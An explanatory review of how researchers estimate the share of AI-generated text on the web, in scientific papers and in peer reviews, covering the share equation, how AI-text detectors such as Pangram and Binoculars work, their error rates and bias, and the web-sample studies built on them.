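# The rising share of AI-generated text on the web, in scientific papers and in peer reviews

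## What is counted and how a share is estimated

A language model is a computer program that predicts, one small piece at a time, what text is likely to come next. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining, and people can then ask it to draft an essay, answer a question or rewrite a paragraph. Language models produced a little web text before 2022, but wide use began on 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot open to the public. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) describes ChatGPT as the first widely available model that could write and revise text, including academic text, about as well as people do. Since its release, human and machine writing have been mixed together, mostly without labels.

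The share of AI-generated text matters to readers because companies and governments address them through the web. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) point out that model-written pages carry the model's conventions of phrasing and presentation, which an institution endorses by publishing them. Journals worry about factual errors and about paper mills, businesses that produce fake publications. On 31 October 2025 arXiv, a server where researchers post papers, stopped accepting unpublished review, survey and position papers in computer science, citing a rise in machine-written ones. Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, note that arXiv gave no figures in its announcement. Model developers are concerned because they take much of their pretraining text from the web, so each generation of models trains partly on the output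 of earlier ones. This may reduce variety and accuracy, a problem researchers call model collapse.

### The bodies of text

To study the web, several research groups draw samples from Common Crawl, a nonprofit founded in 2007 that copies part of the public web about once a month and gives the copies away. Language-model developers use the same copies, which is one reason to study them. Paris, Nagel and colleagues (2026) report in *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* that the month's snapshot holds 2.14 billion pages, collected over two weeks. The crawler cannot reach pages behind logins or content inside apps, and it stays off sites that block it, so most of the large social media platforms are missing. Visokay and colleagues keep only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, because detection is unreliable on short passages. This leaves 58% of the page captures from 2019 to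 2026, and the percentages they report are shares of those remaining captures.

The other web source is the Internet Archive, a digital library whose Wayback Machine has saved pages since 1996. The collection passed one trillion pages in October 2025, according to the Internet Archive's *One Trillion Web Pages Archived* (2025). Researchers have used it to sample newly archived pages.

The scientific collections are tidier. PubMed indexes biomedical literature and adds roughly 1.5 million papers a year. Kobak and colleagues used 15.1 million of its English abstracts, dated 2010 to 2024. PubMed Central, run by the US National Library of Medicine, holds the full text of open-access biomedical papers, so researchers can compare one part of a paper with another. For *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) started with about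 7.1 million papers from PubMed Central and kept the 1.2 million that were in English, dated 2017 to 2025 and divided into the four standard sections (introduction, methods, results, discussion). arXiv holds papers in physics, mathematics, computer science and neighbouring fields, many of them not yet peer reviewed. Volunteer moderators screen submissions, and outsiders see only the accepted ones, so Elazar and Antoniak think their rates understate the machine-written share of all submissions.

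Peer reviews are the reports in which other researchers judge a paper before a journal or conference decides whether to accept it. Most stay confidential, with the large exception of those on OpenReview, a website that many machine-learning conferences use to run their reviewing. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang, Izzo and colleagues, 2024) uses OpenReview reviews from four conferences, including 27,992 written for the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), and compares them with reviews from 15 Nature Portfolio journals.

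### A percentage of what?

Headlines tend to report one number, "the share written by AI", and run together several quantities that can differ by a factor of ten.

Few studies can separate AI-generated text, which a language model wrote in full or nearly in full, from AI-edited text, which a person drafted and a model then revised beyond spelling and grammar. Most count both. Visokay and colleagues use "AI-generated" for text that a model either generated or revised. Liang and colleagues count sentences that a model "substantially modified", and they tested what that includes. When they had ChatGPT correct only the typos and grammar of old human reviews, their estimate barely changed. When they reduced human reviews to outlines and had a model expand them, the method counted almost all of the resulting text as AI text. The method therefore treats a review that ChatGPT wrote from a reviewer's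 own bullet points the same way as one that ChatGPT wrote from the paper alone.

An estimate also depends on whether it measures new text or all text. The share of new text is the fraction of AI-generated or AI-edited documents among those published in a given period. The share of all text is the same fraction among everything present in a collection at one date. If a website has 900 pages from before 2022 and 100 from this year, and half of the new pages but none of the old ones are machine-written, its share of new text is 50% and its share of all text is 5%. Studies of scientific papers and peer reviews sort documents by date, so they usually report the share of new text. Web studies may report either. Visokay and colleagues put the share of all eligible pages at about 24% in August 2026, while an earlier study that they cite found about 35% among newly archived English pages by mid-2025.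 The different denominators explain much of the gap, though the two figures also differ in language coverage. Old and new text are also hard to separate within a web snapshot. Common Crawl had never before visited about 0.7 billion of the addresses in the August 2026 snapshot, but a page that is new to the crawler may be ten years old, and an old address may carry text that was replaced last week.

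The estimated share also depends on the unit counted. Liang and colleagues estimate a share of sentences, and the same share of sentences can correspond to very different shares of reviews. Suppose that 10% of the sentences in a set of reviews are AI text and that each review has 20 sentences. If all the AI sentences are in reviews written entirely by AI, 10% of reviews contain AI text. If they are instead spread at random across all reviews, about 88% of reviews contain at least one.

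The same spread appears in real data. Holzwarth and colleagues applied one method to one collection of papers dated December 2025 and found signs of AI writing in 32% of random 255-word passages from the methods sections, 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers. A full paper runs to about 5,000 words and counts if a model was used on any part of it, so a longer text has more chances to qualify. A detector that classifies each document as a whole can instead give a lower share for longer texts. Elazar and Antoniak took 430 computer-science papers whose abstracts had been flagged by Pangram, a commercial detector, and ran it on the full texts, where it flagged 58%. The count could only fall in this test, because it left out papers whose abstracts were not flagged, but the result suggests that many authors use a model for the abstract and much less for the rest.

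### The share equation

Whatever they count, nearly all of these studies rest on one piece of arithmetic. Choose a sign that turns up more often in AI text than in human text. It can be a word such as "delves", or a flag from a detection program. Let *h* be the fraction of human documents that show the sign, *m* the fraction of AI-generated or AI-edited documents that show it, and *a* the share of such documents in the collection. The fraction of all documents that show the sign, *r*, is then a weighted average of the two rates:

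r = (1 − a)h + a·m

Researchers can count *r*. They want *a*. Rearranging gives

a = (r − h) / (m − h)

In an invented example, a certain word appears in 250 of 1,000 abstracts, so r = 0.25. People use the word in 10% of their abstracts and language models in 60% of theirs. The AI-generated share is therefore (0.25 − 0.10) / (0.60 − 0.10) = 0.30, or 300 abstracts. As a check, 10% of the 700 human abstracts is 70 and 60% of the 300 AI abstracts is 180, which add up to the 250 abstracts that contain the word.

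The true share is 30%, but the raw rate is 25% and the excess over the human rate is 15 percentage points. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen described the same problem for disease screening in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). They showed that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is and gave the correction, which statisticians still call the Rogan-Gladen adjustment.

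The formula is exact, but the estimate is only as accurate as the values of *h* and *m*. With *r* = 0.25 and *h* = 0.10, as in the example, the estimated share rises from 30% to 50% if models use the word in 40% of their abstracts instead of 60%. If *m* stays at 0.60 and *h* falls to 0.05, the estimate is 36%. When *m* and *h* are nearly equal, the denominator is close to zero, and small errors in the inputs cause large errors in the estimate. The word's frequency carries no information about the share if *m* and *h* are exactly equal.

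### Where h and m come from

The main methods differ chiefly in how they fill in these two numbers.

A detector is a program that scores a single document as human-written or AI-written. The sign is the detector's flag, so *h* is its false-positive rate, the fraction of human documents it wrongly flags, and *m* is its sensitivity, the fraction of AI-generated or AI-edited documents it catches. Researchers measure both on text of known origin. Visokay and colleagues measured *h* on the same kind of pages they wanted to study, using 30 Common Crawl snapshots from before January 2022, when almost any flag had to be a mistake. For *m* they had to use labelled AI text from elsewhere, such as essays and news items that other researchers had generated for testing.

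Excess-word studies use marker words, which are style words that language models favour more than people did before 2023. Kobak and colleagues extrapolated each word's 2021 and 2022 frequencies to 2024 and used the result as *h*. They did not estimate *m*, but *m* cannot exceed 1, so the share must be at least (r − h)/(1 − h). This lower bound is itself at least r − h, the frequency gap. In the invented example, the two lower bounds are 16.7% and 15%, and the true share is 30%. The best-known result of this kind, at least 13.5% of PubMed abstracts in 2024, is a frequency gap.

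A mixture model treats a collection as a mix of human and AI text and estimates the proportions from many words at once. It learns the word frequencies of each kind from reference texts of known origin. Liang and colleagues used ICLR reviews from 2018 to 2022 as the human sample. For the AI sample, they gave a language model the papers and the conference's reviewing instructions and had it write reviews. From these samples they computed how probable each sentence is as human text and as AI text, using only its adjectives, and then chose the AI share *a* that makes the observed sentences most probable overall. The word frequencies in AI text, *m*, therefore depend on which model the researchers chose and how they prompted it. Holzwarth and colleagues compare two mixture-model studies of computer-science abstracts from early 2024, which estimated shares of 35% and 18%.

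The papers' notation is easy to confuse because they use different letters for the same quantities. For example, *q* is the expected human frequency in Kobak and colleagues' paper but the observed frequency in Holzwarth and colleagues' paper.

| Study | r (observed) | h (human text) | m (AI text) | a (share) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kobak and colleagues | p | q, from the 2021–2022 trend | unknown | at least p − q |
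| Holzwarth and colleagues | q | p_human, from the 2018–2022 trend | p_LLM, at most 1 | β |
| Liang and colleagues | adjectives in the reviews | P, from older reviews | Q, from prompted reviews | α |
| Elazar and Antoniak | p̂ | false-positive rate, from 2020–2022 papers | set to 1 | adjusted p̂ |
| Visokay and colleagues | detector flags | 1 − specificity, mainly from pre-2022 pages | sensitivity, from labelled collections | θ |

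### Why nobody can check the answer directly

There is almost no way to confirm whether a text published after 2022 was written with AI. Many authors who use a model do not disclose it, as Holzwarth and colleagues note, and a finished text seldom shows how it was drafted. Elazar and Antoniak call the errors of their methods on recent papers practically impossible to evaluate. Even a dispute over a single text can remain unresolved. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denied using AI, and there was no conclusive finding when Visokay and colleagues wrote about the case.

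Researchers test their methods on mixtures they make themselves. Liang and colleagues blended human and AI reviews in known proportions, from 0 to 25% AI, and estimated the AI share to within 2.4 percentage points. Their method also worked when the AI reviews in the test came from a different prompt than those in the reference sample. This is good evidence that the method works when real AI text resembles the text the researchers generated. But researchers can't tell from these mixtures whether the resemblance remains after reviewers have chosen their own prompts and rewritten the parts they disliked.

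The human rate can be estimated more reliably, since there are decades of older text to measure, but after 2022 it too is a projection. People may pick up words they often see in machine prose, or drop words that now look suspicious. For this reason, *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) distinguishes the claim that wording has departed from its old trend from the claim that a language model processed the abstracts, which needs a separate assumption. Holzwarth and colleagues expect changes in people's own vocabulary to be smaller and slower than the effect of direct editing. That expectation seems reasonable for 2023 but less safe with each further year.

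No older text can be used to estimate *m*. Visokay and colleagues let the sensitivity of their detectors shift after 2021, because newer models may write in ways the detectors catch less often or more often. But they cannot work out the size of the shift from the flags alone, because a detector that catches half as much AI text produces the same drop in flags as a web with less AI text on it. They can distinguish the two only by assuming in advance how far sensitivity is likely to have moved.

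## How AI-text detectors work and how often they err

A detector gives each text a score and flags texts that fall on one side of a threshold chosen by the user. A stricter threshold wrongly flags fewer human texts (a lower *h*) but also catches fewer AI texts (a lower *m*). Researchers who count AI text mostly use supervised classifiers, which learn from labeled examples, or zero-shot detectors, which need no labeled examples and use existing language models to compute how predictable a text is.

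### Classifiers trained on paired texts

Pangram, from Pangram Labs, is a supervised classifier. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) describes its training, which began with about 28 million human documents from 2021 or earlier. For a given human document, Emi and Spero had a language model write a "synthetic mirror", a counterpart with closely matching content. One way to do this is to ask a model for a title that fits a human essay, and then for a new essay with that title. Since the two texts share a topic and genre, the classifier has to separate them by their wording and structure.

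Mirroring all 28 million documents would have cost too much, and most pairs would have added little because the network soon classified them without error. Emi and Spero therefore trained a first version on part of the data, ran it on the large pool of human text and collected the documents it wrongly flagged. They added these documents and their mirrors to the training set and trained the network again. This procedure, called hard negative mining, lowers the false-positive rate on the kinds of text in the pool.

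That version of Pangram sorted texts into human and AI. Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to AI-edited text in *EditLens*. They had three language models revise human-written reviews, stories, news items and educational web pages under 303 instructions, from fixing mistakes to rewriting in more detail. They then measured how much each edit changed the text. One measure was the cosine distance between the two versions' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. This distance is zero for identical texts and grows as they diverge. Edited texts with a distance below 0.03 counted as human writing. Three annotators compared pairs of edited versions and picked the one with more AI editing. Agreement between their choices and the cosine measure was 0.67 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

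Finally, Thai and colleagues trained a language model to predict the distance from the edited text alone, since a user of a detector almost never has the original. The model outputs a score between 0 and 1. According to *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026), a small version that anyone can download classifies text scoring below 0.16 as human, above 0.63 as AI-generated, and in between as AI-edited. In the same paper, "notably" appeared 27 times as often in AI-edited text as in human text, and "consequently" 21 times as often. A classifier that works on raw text can learn such word preferences without anyone listing them.

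According to Pangram's notes on version 3.1 of its commercial detector, the label "fully AI-generated" can include text that a person wrote and a model then rewrote so heavily that AI became the main author. The company also made version 3.1 less sensitive to light AI assistance than version 3.0, so the newer version could count fewer lightly assisted texts in the same collection.

### Binoculars and the predictability of text

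The best-known zero-shot detector in these studies is Binoculars, which Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, built from two closely related language models. At each point in a text, a language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Perplexity measures how improbable the actual tokens were according to the model. In logarithmic form it is

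log PPL = −(1/L) Σᵢ log qᵢ(xᵢ)

where L is the number of tokens and qᵢ(xᵢ) is the probability that the model gave to the token at position i, given everything before it. Text from language models tends to have low perplexity, because they mostly choose tokens that they and similar models rate as probable.

Perplexity alone fails when someone gives a model an unusual prompt. Hans and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. To a program that has not seen the prompt, those words are improbable in one passage whoever wrote it, and the perplexity of the result was well above the average for human text. To correct for this, Binoculars divides by a second quantity, the cross-perplexity:

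log X-PPL = −(1/L) Σᵢ Σᵥ pᵢ(v) log qᵢ(v)

Here pᵢ(v) is the probability that a second model, the "performer", assigns to candidate token v at position i, and q is the probability from the "observer", the model also used to calculate perplexity. Cross-perplexity therefore measures how improbable the performer's predicted tokens are, on average, under the observer. The Binoculars score is the ratio log PPL / log X-PPL.

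Suppose a text begins "The cat sat on the" and only three continuations are possible. The performer gives "mat" a probability of 0.6, "sofa" 0.3 and "moon" 0.1, and the observer gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. With natural logarithms, the cross-perplexity term is 0.6 × 0.69 + 0.3 × 0.92 + 0.1 × 2.30 = 0.92. If the text continues with "mat", the score is 0.69 / 0.92 = 0.75. If it continues with "moon", the score is 2.30 / 0.92 = 2.5. For a whole text, the detector averages the numerator and the denominator over all positions before dividing, and Hans and colleagues classify anything below about 0.90 as AI text. The capybara passage scored 0.73.

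A low Binoculars score means that a language model could easily have produced the text, so human texts that models have memorised also score low. The US Constitution scored 0.76, and three of the eleven famous texts that Hans and colleagues tested fell on the AI side of the threshold. On ordinary prose, Binoculars detected more than 90% of ChatGPT's texts and wrongly flagged 0.01% of human ones.

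### Sensitivity in controlled tests

Detectors have done worse in other researchers' tests. Before their web study, Visokay and colleagues tried five detectors and kept two, Binoculars and the downloadable EditLens model, which they call open Pangram. They set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of the human texts in a validation set, then ran the detectors on collections of texts whose origin was known. RAID covers many genres and many language models, mostly from 2023. AITDNA has 258 English essays and scientific texts that recruited authors wrote with current models, which typically produced about three quarters of the words. A multilingual collection contains essays, papers, reviews, news and social media posts, and its AI text also comes from 2023 models.

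| Share of AI texts flagged | Open Pangram | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| RAID, fully AI-generated English | 72.0% | 72.7% |
| AITDNA, co-written English | 94.2% | 34.1% |
| Multilingual collection, non-English | 36.3% | 15.1% |

The two detectors perform similarly on RAID but very differently on everything else. The gap on co-written text is consistent with how they work. Thai and colleagues trained open Pangram on edited texts, whereas a person's own words raise a text's perplexity and can push it over the Binoculars threshold for human writing. Binoculars flagged fewer than half of the AITDNA documents in which a model wrote more than three quarters of the words. Open Pangram errs in the other direction, flagging at least a quarter of the documents in which the model wrote less than a quarter of the words.

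Open Pangram catches a larger share of the co-written texts in AITDNA than of the fully AI-generated texts in RAID, likely because of the age of the models that produced them. Open Pangram was trained on text from 2025 models, whose style is probably closer to that of the current models behind AITDNA than to that of the 2023 models behind RAID.

The fourth collection shows how much better a detector does on text that resembles its training data. Thai and colleagues released these test texts along with the EditLens training data, and open Pangram is almost perfect on them because they come from the same sources and mostly the same language models as its training texts. Visokay and colleagues left them out. Including them would have raised open Pangram's average sensitivity to fully AI-generated English from 0.725 to 0.899. The texts are still a fair test of Binoculars, which had no labelled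 training data. Emi and Spero had seen a similar effect with email. A version of Pangram trained without any email wrongly flagged 0.8% of the messages in Enron, a large public archive of company email, and missed about 2% of AI imitations. After they added Enron messages to the training set, it made no errors on 1,000 other Enron messages.

Developers' figures for commercial detectors need the same caution. Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues (2026) report in *Pangram 4 Technical Report* that Pangram 4 wrongly flags 0.0041% of human texts and misses 0.34% of AI texts. Visokay and colleagues ran Pangram 4 on RAID, where it missed 36% of the AI texts that open Pangram had missed and 4% of those that open Pangram had caught. Open Pangram missed 28% of the AI texts, which implies that Pangram 4 missed about 13% of them (0.36 × 0.28 + 0.04 × 0.72), nearly forty times the published rate. RAID's AI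 texts come from older language models, which may account for part of the difference. Even so, a miss rate measured on one collection of texts is hard to apply to another.

Commercial detectors have done fairly well on simple cases in independent tests. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a Becker Friedman Institute paper by Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas, compared Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai with an open-source baseline. Chicago Booth reports that all three commercial tools recognised AI text reasonably well in medium-length and long passages but were less accurate below 50 words. Epoch AI, a research organisation, also found that the three did well on AI text from plain prompts, but they missed 10% to 18% of passages in which a model imitated a given style. Scientific writing was the hardest genre for all three. In the worst case, Pangram missed 48% of the scientific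 passages from Google's Gemini. That figure is more relevant to counts of AI text in journals than an average over genres.

Sensitivity also changes as new language models appear. In May 2026 Pangram (2026) acknowledged that its detector had been classifying some text from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models as human-written, and released version 3.3 to reduce the problem. A downloaded detector stays the same unless its developers publish a new version. Sensitivity also generally falls when a person or program rewrites AI text.

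### False positives on pages from before 2022

Visokay and colleagues chose a threshold for open Pangram that should have falsely flagged 1% of human-written pages. But the detector flagged 4.5% of 1.3 million English-only pages in Common Crawl snapshots from before 2022, where nearly every flag is an error. It flagged 28.5% of bilingual pages, those where Common Crawl detected English and at least one other language.

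| Share of pre-2022 pages flagged | Open Pangram | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| English-only pages | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| Bilingual pages | 28.5% | 2.8% |
| English-only, .com | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| English-only, .gov | 3.4% | 4.7% |
| English-only, .edu | 2.2% | 4.9% |
| English-only, 500–900 characters | 3.7% | 6.9% |
| English-only, 1,800 characters or more | 5.9% | 1.3% |

The false flags cluster on particular websites, so Visokay and colleagues suspect that page templates trigger them more than the writing does. This is plausible because the validation texts are clean prose, while text extracted from a web page can include leftover menus and notices. The language tag also covers the whole captured page, so a page can count as bilingual because of its navigation links or footer.

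To check whether some of the flagged pages really contained early machine text, Visokay and colleagues ran Pangram 4 on 20,100 of the old pages. Open Pangram had flagged 1,593 of these. Pangram 4 flagged none of those and only two of the others. On RAID, Pangram 4 had detected 96% of the AI texts that open Pangram detected, so it should have flagged most of the 1,593 pages if they had contained AI text.

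Uneven false-positive rates can distort comparisons as well as totals. Among pages written before any capable language model existed, open Pangram flagged .com pages more than twice as often as .edu pages. A study that reported raw flags for pages from 2019 would have wrongly found more AI text on commercial sites than on educational ones.

The rate also depends on how researchers use a detector. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* applied the same open Pangram model to random samples of English-language pages and found signs of AI on only about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. Pew counted any score of 0.2 or more as a sign of AI and extracted the text differently. Its samples also mirrored the web, whereas Visokay and colleagues over-sampled the most heavily linked sites, where open Pangram makes the most errors (7.9% of English-only pages in the top group).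 Any of these differences may have contributed to Pew's lower rate. Researchers therefore have to measure *h* again for each study, using old texts from the same source, processed in the same way.

### When two detectors agree

A second detector adds information only if it makes different mistakes. Visokay and colleagues compared how often two detectors flagged the same text with how often they would have done so by chance. Open Pangram and Binoculars both flagged 5,278 human pages, close to the 5,422 expected by chance. Their flags overlapped more on AI text, with a correlation of 0.27 on RAID, where 0 means no relation and 1 means they always agree.

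The same correlation was 0.43 between open Pangram and Pangram 4, and 0.56 on co-written text. Both detectors come from Pangram Labs, which may have used similar methods or training data. A statistical model that treated their flags as independent would count some of the same evidence twice and report too narrow a margin of error, so Visokay and colleagues left Pangram 4 out of their estimate.

To cross-check its results, Pew compared open Pangram with the commercial Pangram 3.3 on 62,370 pages and found that they agreed on 96% of them. The chance-corrected agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.61, which implies that the detectors would have agreed on about 90% of pages by chance, since most pages are human-written and both detectors rarely flag anything. Pew had also chosen its threshold of 0.2 to bring the two detectors' results close together. The comparison shows that Pew's trend does not depend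 on which Pangram product it used, but it can't rule out an error that both share.

Binoculars avoids the problem of shared origin, but it may contribute little on real web pages. When Visokay and colleagues fitted their statistical model, the implied difference between its sensitivity and its false-positive rate on English pages was between −0.06 and 0.04, depending on the type of page. This difference is *m* − *h*, the denominator of the share equation, and when it is this close to zero, the detector's flags carry almost no information. The web estimate therefore depends mainly on open Pangram, even though it uses two detectors.

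### From flags to a share

With measured error rates, the Rogan-Gladen adjustment turns a flag rate into an estimated share. Suppose that open Pangram flags 20% of a set of English-only pages. With *h* = 4.5% and *m* = 72.5%,

a = (0.20 − 0.045) / (0.725 − 0.045) = 0.155 / 0.68 ≈ 0.23

The estimate is that 23% of pages are AI-generated. Out of 1,000 pages, about 228 would be AI-generated and 772 human-written. The detector would flag 165 of the AI-generated pages and 35 of the human-written ones, which gives the 200 flags observed. Correcting for false flags lowers the figure, but correcting for missed AI text raises it by more.

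If the researchers had used the inflated sensitivity of 0.899, they would have estimated 18%, about a fifth too low. Across the collections that remain after this exclusion, Open Pangram's sensitivity to English text with any AI involvement still ranges from 0.66 to 1.00. The same 20% flag rate therefore implies a share ranging from 25% at the lowest sensitivity to 16% at the highest.

Bilingual pages are harder. If the detector flags 40% of them and *h* = 28.5%, the estimate is

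a = (0.40 − 0.285) / (0.725 − 0.285) = 0.115 / 0.44 ≈ 0.26

If the actual false-positive rate has since fallen to 25%, perhaps because websites have changed their templates, the estimate becomes 0.15 / 0.475, or about 32%. An error of 3.5 percentage points in *h* therefore changes the estimate by more than five points. Because most of the flags in this example are false, a small error in the number subtracted is large relative to the number left.

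The false-positive rate, *h*, matters most when AI text is rare. When a detector flags 6% of texts, the implied AI share is about 2% if *h* is 4.5%, but 7% if *h* is 1%. Detectors therefore can't easily measure the AI share in the first months after ChatGPT's release, though the later rise is clear.

For non-English pages, the weak point is sensitivity. Suppose open Pangram flags 10% of them and *h* is 1%. With the measured sensitivity of 0.363, the AI share is 0.09 / 0.353, or about 25%. If the real sensitivity on these pages is 0.50, the share is 18%, and at 0.70 the share is 13%. At 0.363, the detector catches little more than one AI page in three, so each page it catches represents nearly three, and any error in the sensitivity is magnified in the same proportion.

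There is good reason to doubt that 0.363 applies to the web. It is a single average over eight languages, based on AI text from 2023, and more than half of the non-English pages in the sample are in languages that none of the validation sets include. Pangram 4 caught 70.8% of the same non-English texts, so they contain a detectable signal that open Pangram misses. Visokay and colleagues regard 0.363 as a minimum. Their non-English estimate is too high if open Pangram does better than that on real pages, and too low if AI text from newer models or in untested languages is harder to detect. Comparisons between English and non-English pages are therefore less reliable than comparisons among English pages.

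### Writers using a second language

The most serious criticism of detectors has been that they penalise people who write in a second language. In 2023 Weixin Liang and other researchers ran commercial detectors on essays that non-native speakers had written for TOEFL, an English proficiency test. According to Hans and colleagues, the detectors wrongly flagged 48% to 76% of the essays. A plausible cause is that learners tend to use common words in simple constructions, which language models rate as highly probable. A detector that treats low perplexity as a sign of AI text will misclassify such prose.

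Later tests have found much lower false-positive rates. Hans and colleagues ran Binoculars on essays from a website for English learners and on grammar-corrected versions of the same essays. It correctly classified 99.67% of each set. Emi and Spero found that GPTZero's detector, as updated in October 2023, flagged seven of the 91 TOEFL essays (7.7%). Pangram flagged none. It also flagged none of 3,907 essays by school students learning English, and about five of 5,600 essays (0.09%) by undergraduates at Asian universities.

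These results make it hard to maintain that all detectors are heavily biased against non-native writers, as the 2023 figures suggested. They don't settle whether such bias affects the studies discussed here. The later figures come from developers who tested their own detector or a competitor's, using versions from 2024 or earlier. A detector that makes no errors on 91 essays could still have a true error rate of about 3%. The essays are also school and university exercises, which differ from the abstracts and peer reviews that researchers write in a second language.

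When a detector is used to estimate the share of AI-generated text, this kind of bias means that its false-positive rate varies between groups of authors. Researchers can measure the variation by running the detector on each group's writing from before 2022. Without that check, a high rate of flagged text in one country could mean that authors there often use a language model to polish their English, or that the detector mistakes their own English for a model's.

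### Judging one author

In a set of 1,000 essays, of which 50 are AI-generated, a detector with the error rates of open Pangram on English-only pages would flag about 36 of the AI essays and 43 of the 950 human ones. The adjustment would correct the flag rate of 7.9% to the true share of 5%, but more than half of the flagged essays would still be human-written. The adjustment subtracts the expected number of false flags without identifying them, so it doesn't help a teacher or editor decide about a single essay.

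Commercial detectors have far lower false-positive rates, but they also process far more text. Pangram 4's published rate is one false flag in about 24,000 human-written documents. Pangram had 120,000 monthly users in June 2026, according to The Decoder (2026). If each of them submitted ten human-written documents a month, Pangram would falsely flag about 50 documents. Outside tests are too small to confirm so low a rate. Wheeler's *Pangram is good* cites an independent check of legal briefs in which Pangram had one false positive in 800. At that rate, the same users would receive 1,500 false flags a month, although a single error in 800 leaves the true rate very uncertain.

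A detector's result for a single text can also be unstable, which an average rate doesn't show. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, the essayist deBoer describes being accused of using AI in one section of an old post. Pangram rated that section 100% AI-written with high confidence, but when deBoer submitted the whole essay of about 5,000 words, it rated the essay 100% human with high confidence. Las Vergnas (2026), in *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts*, reports trials in which Pangram gave different labels to passages containing the same sentences when the surrounding text changed. Researchers counting over many documents can include such errors in *h* and *m*, but an accused author has only one result.

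Las Vergnas also objects that even a perfect detector would not measure a researcher's intellectual work. One researcher might have a language model construct an argument and accept it unread, while another develops the same argument in a long exchange with the model, testing each step. If both then ask the model to write it up and receive identical text, the detector would correctly flag both, and a university that used the flag to measure intellectual work would treat them alike.

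Pangram, which sells an AI-text detector, says the detector's errors can lead to false accusations that damage reputations and cause emotional trauma. Turnitin, which sells plagiarism and AI detection to universities, warns them not to use its AI report as the sole basis for decisions against a student.

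## Detector counts on samples of web pages

Four groups have run detectors on large samples of web pages, and their latest figures for the AI-generated share range from 10% to about 50%. Much of the spread arises because the highest figures are shares of new text, while the lowest is a share of everything in a snapshot. Two of the studies are harder to reconcile because their figures differ by a factor of three even though they used the same archive and the same open detector.

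### New articles and newly archived pages

The best-known figure, that half of all new online articles are AI-generated, comes from Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (2026). Graphite is a marketing agency that helps companies attract visitors from search engines and chatbots, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. It randomly sampled 55,400 English articles from Common Crawl, each at least 100 words long and dated between January 2020 and March 2026. Each page also had article schema markup, which is code that identifies the page as an article to search engines.

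Graphite ran three commercial detectors (Pangram, GPTZero and Copyleaks) on every article and averaged their results. For Pangram and Copyleaks, an article counted as AI-generated if the detector classified more than half of its text as AI-generated. For GPTZero, it counted if the detector labelled it "AI" or "mixed". By this measure, 35.9% of new articles were AI-generated within a year of ChatGPT's release and 48% within two years. The share has stayed close to half since then, at 49.6% in the first quarter of 2025 and 49.9% in the first quarter of 2026.

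The detectors wrongly flagged between 1.4% and 1.8% of the articles dated before ChatGPT. On average, they missed 2% or less of 6,000 articles that Graphite generated with three recent models. If those rates hold for real articles, correcting for the errors with the share equation changes the latest figure by only 0.3 points. But Graphite generated all the test articles by having a model expand a 100-word summary, and it did not test AI drafts that people had edited. If the detectors catch only 85% of the AI articles that companies publish, the share is about 58%.

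An earlier version, Graphite's *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans* (2025), used one detector with a false-positive rate of 4.2% and gave figures 3.3 points higher on average. The share was so close to 50% that this difference led to the headline that AI had overtaken people in November 2024. Graphite now marks the older study as superseded.

The plateau, which matters more than the exact level, is probably real for this kind of article. All three detectors show a similar trend, and they caught nearly all of the test articles from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6. However, Pangram acknowledged in May 2026 that its detector had been missing text from the newest models, and Graphite had run that detector the month before. A falling detection rate could make a rising share look flat. The plateau also may not hold for other pages, since the publishers most likely to label their articles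 for search engines are those that want search traffic, and they had the most to gain from adopting AI early.

Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) points out that many articles are now neither purely human nor purely AI. But GPTZero labelled only 6.4% of the articles as mixed, and Pangram found AI-assisted text in only 1.9%. Either few publishers combine human and AI writing, or the detectors classify mixed articles as entirely human or entirely AI.

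Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, found a lower share in a broader sample of new web pages, about 35% of which were AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. They used the Internet Archive's index to find pages first saved in each of 33 months between August 2022 and May 2025, aiming for 10,000 a month. They took at most one page from each website so that prolific sites would not dominate. They extracted the longest paragraph from the oldest saved copy of each page, excluded paragraphs that were under 100 words or not in English, and ran version 3 of Pangram's commercial detector on the rest.

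This is the raw share of pages flagged, uncorrected for detector errors. A page that is new to the Internet Archive can be several years old, which would pull the share below that of truly new pages. The sample also includes only one page per site, so a site with thousands of AI articles counts once, whereas a random sample of pages would weight it by its number of pages. These differences, together with Graphite's restriction to articles, could easily explain the gap between 35% and 50%.

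Dolezal and colleagues also tested six popular beliefs about the effects of AI text. For each one, they chose a measurable feature and checked whether it rose or fell with the AI share from month to month. As the AI share grew, pages became more alike in meaning (a correlation of 0.47) and more positive in tone (0.56). These monthly correlations are weak evidence, because anything else that changed steadily between 2022 and 2025 would also have moved with the AI share. A direct comparison also found AI pages more alike and more positive than human pages, but the difference was much larger for tone. The average similarity between AI pages was 0.070, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. This is 33% higher than the 0.053 for human pages, but two AI pages picked at random still have almost nothing in common. The average positivity score was 0.70 for AI pages and 0.34 for human pages.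 Some of that gap may reflect subject matter, since businesses use AI to promote products, and promotional text is cheerful whether a person or an AI writes it.

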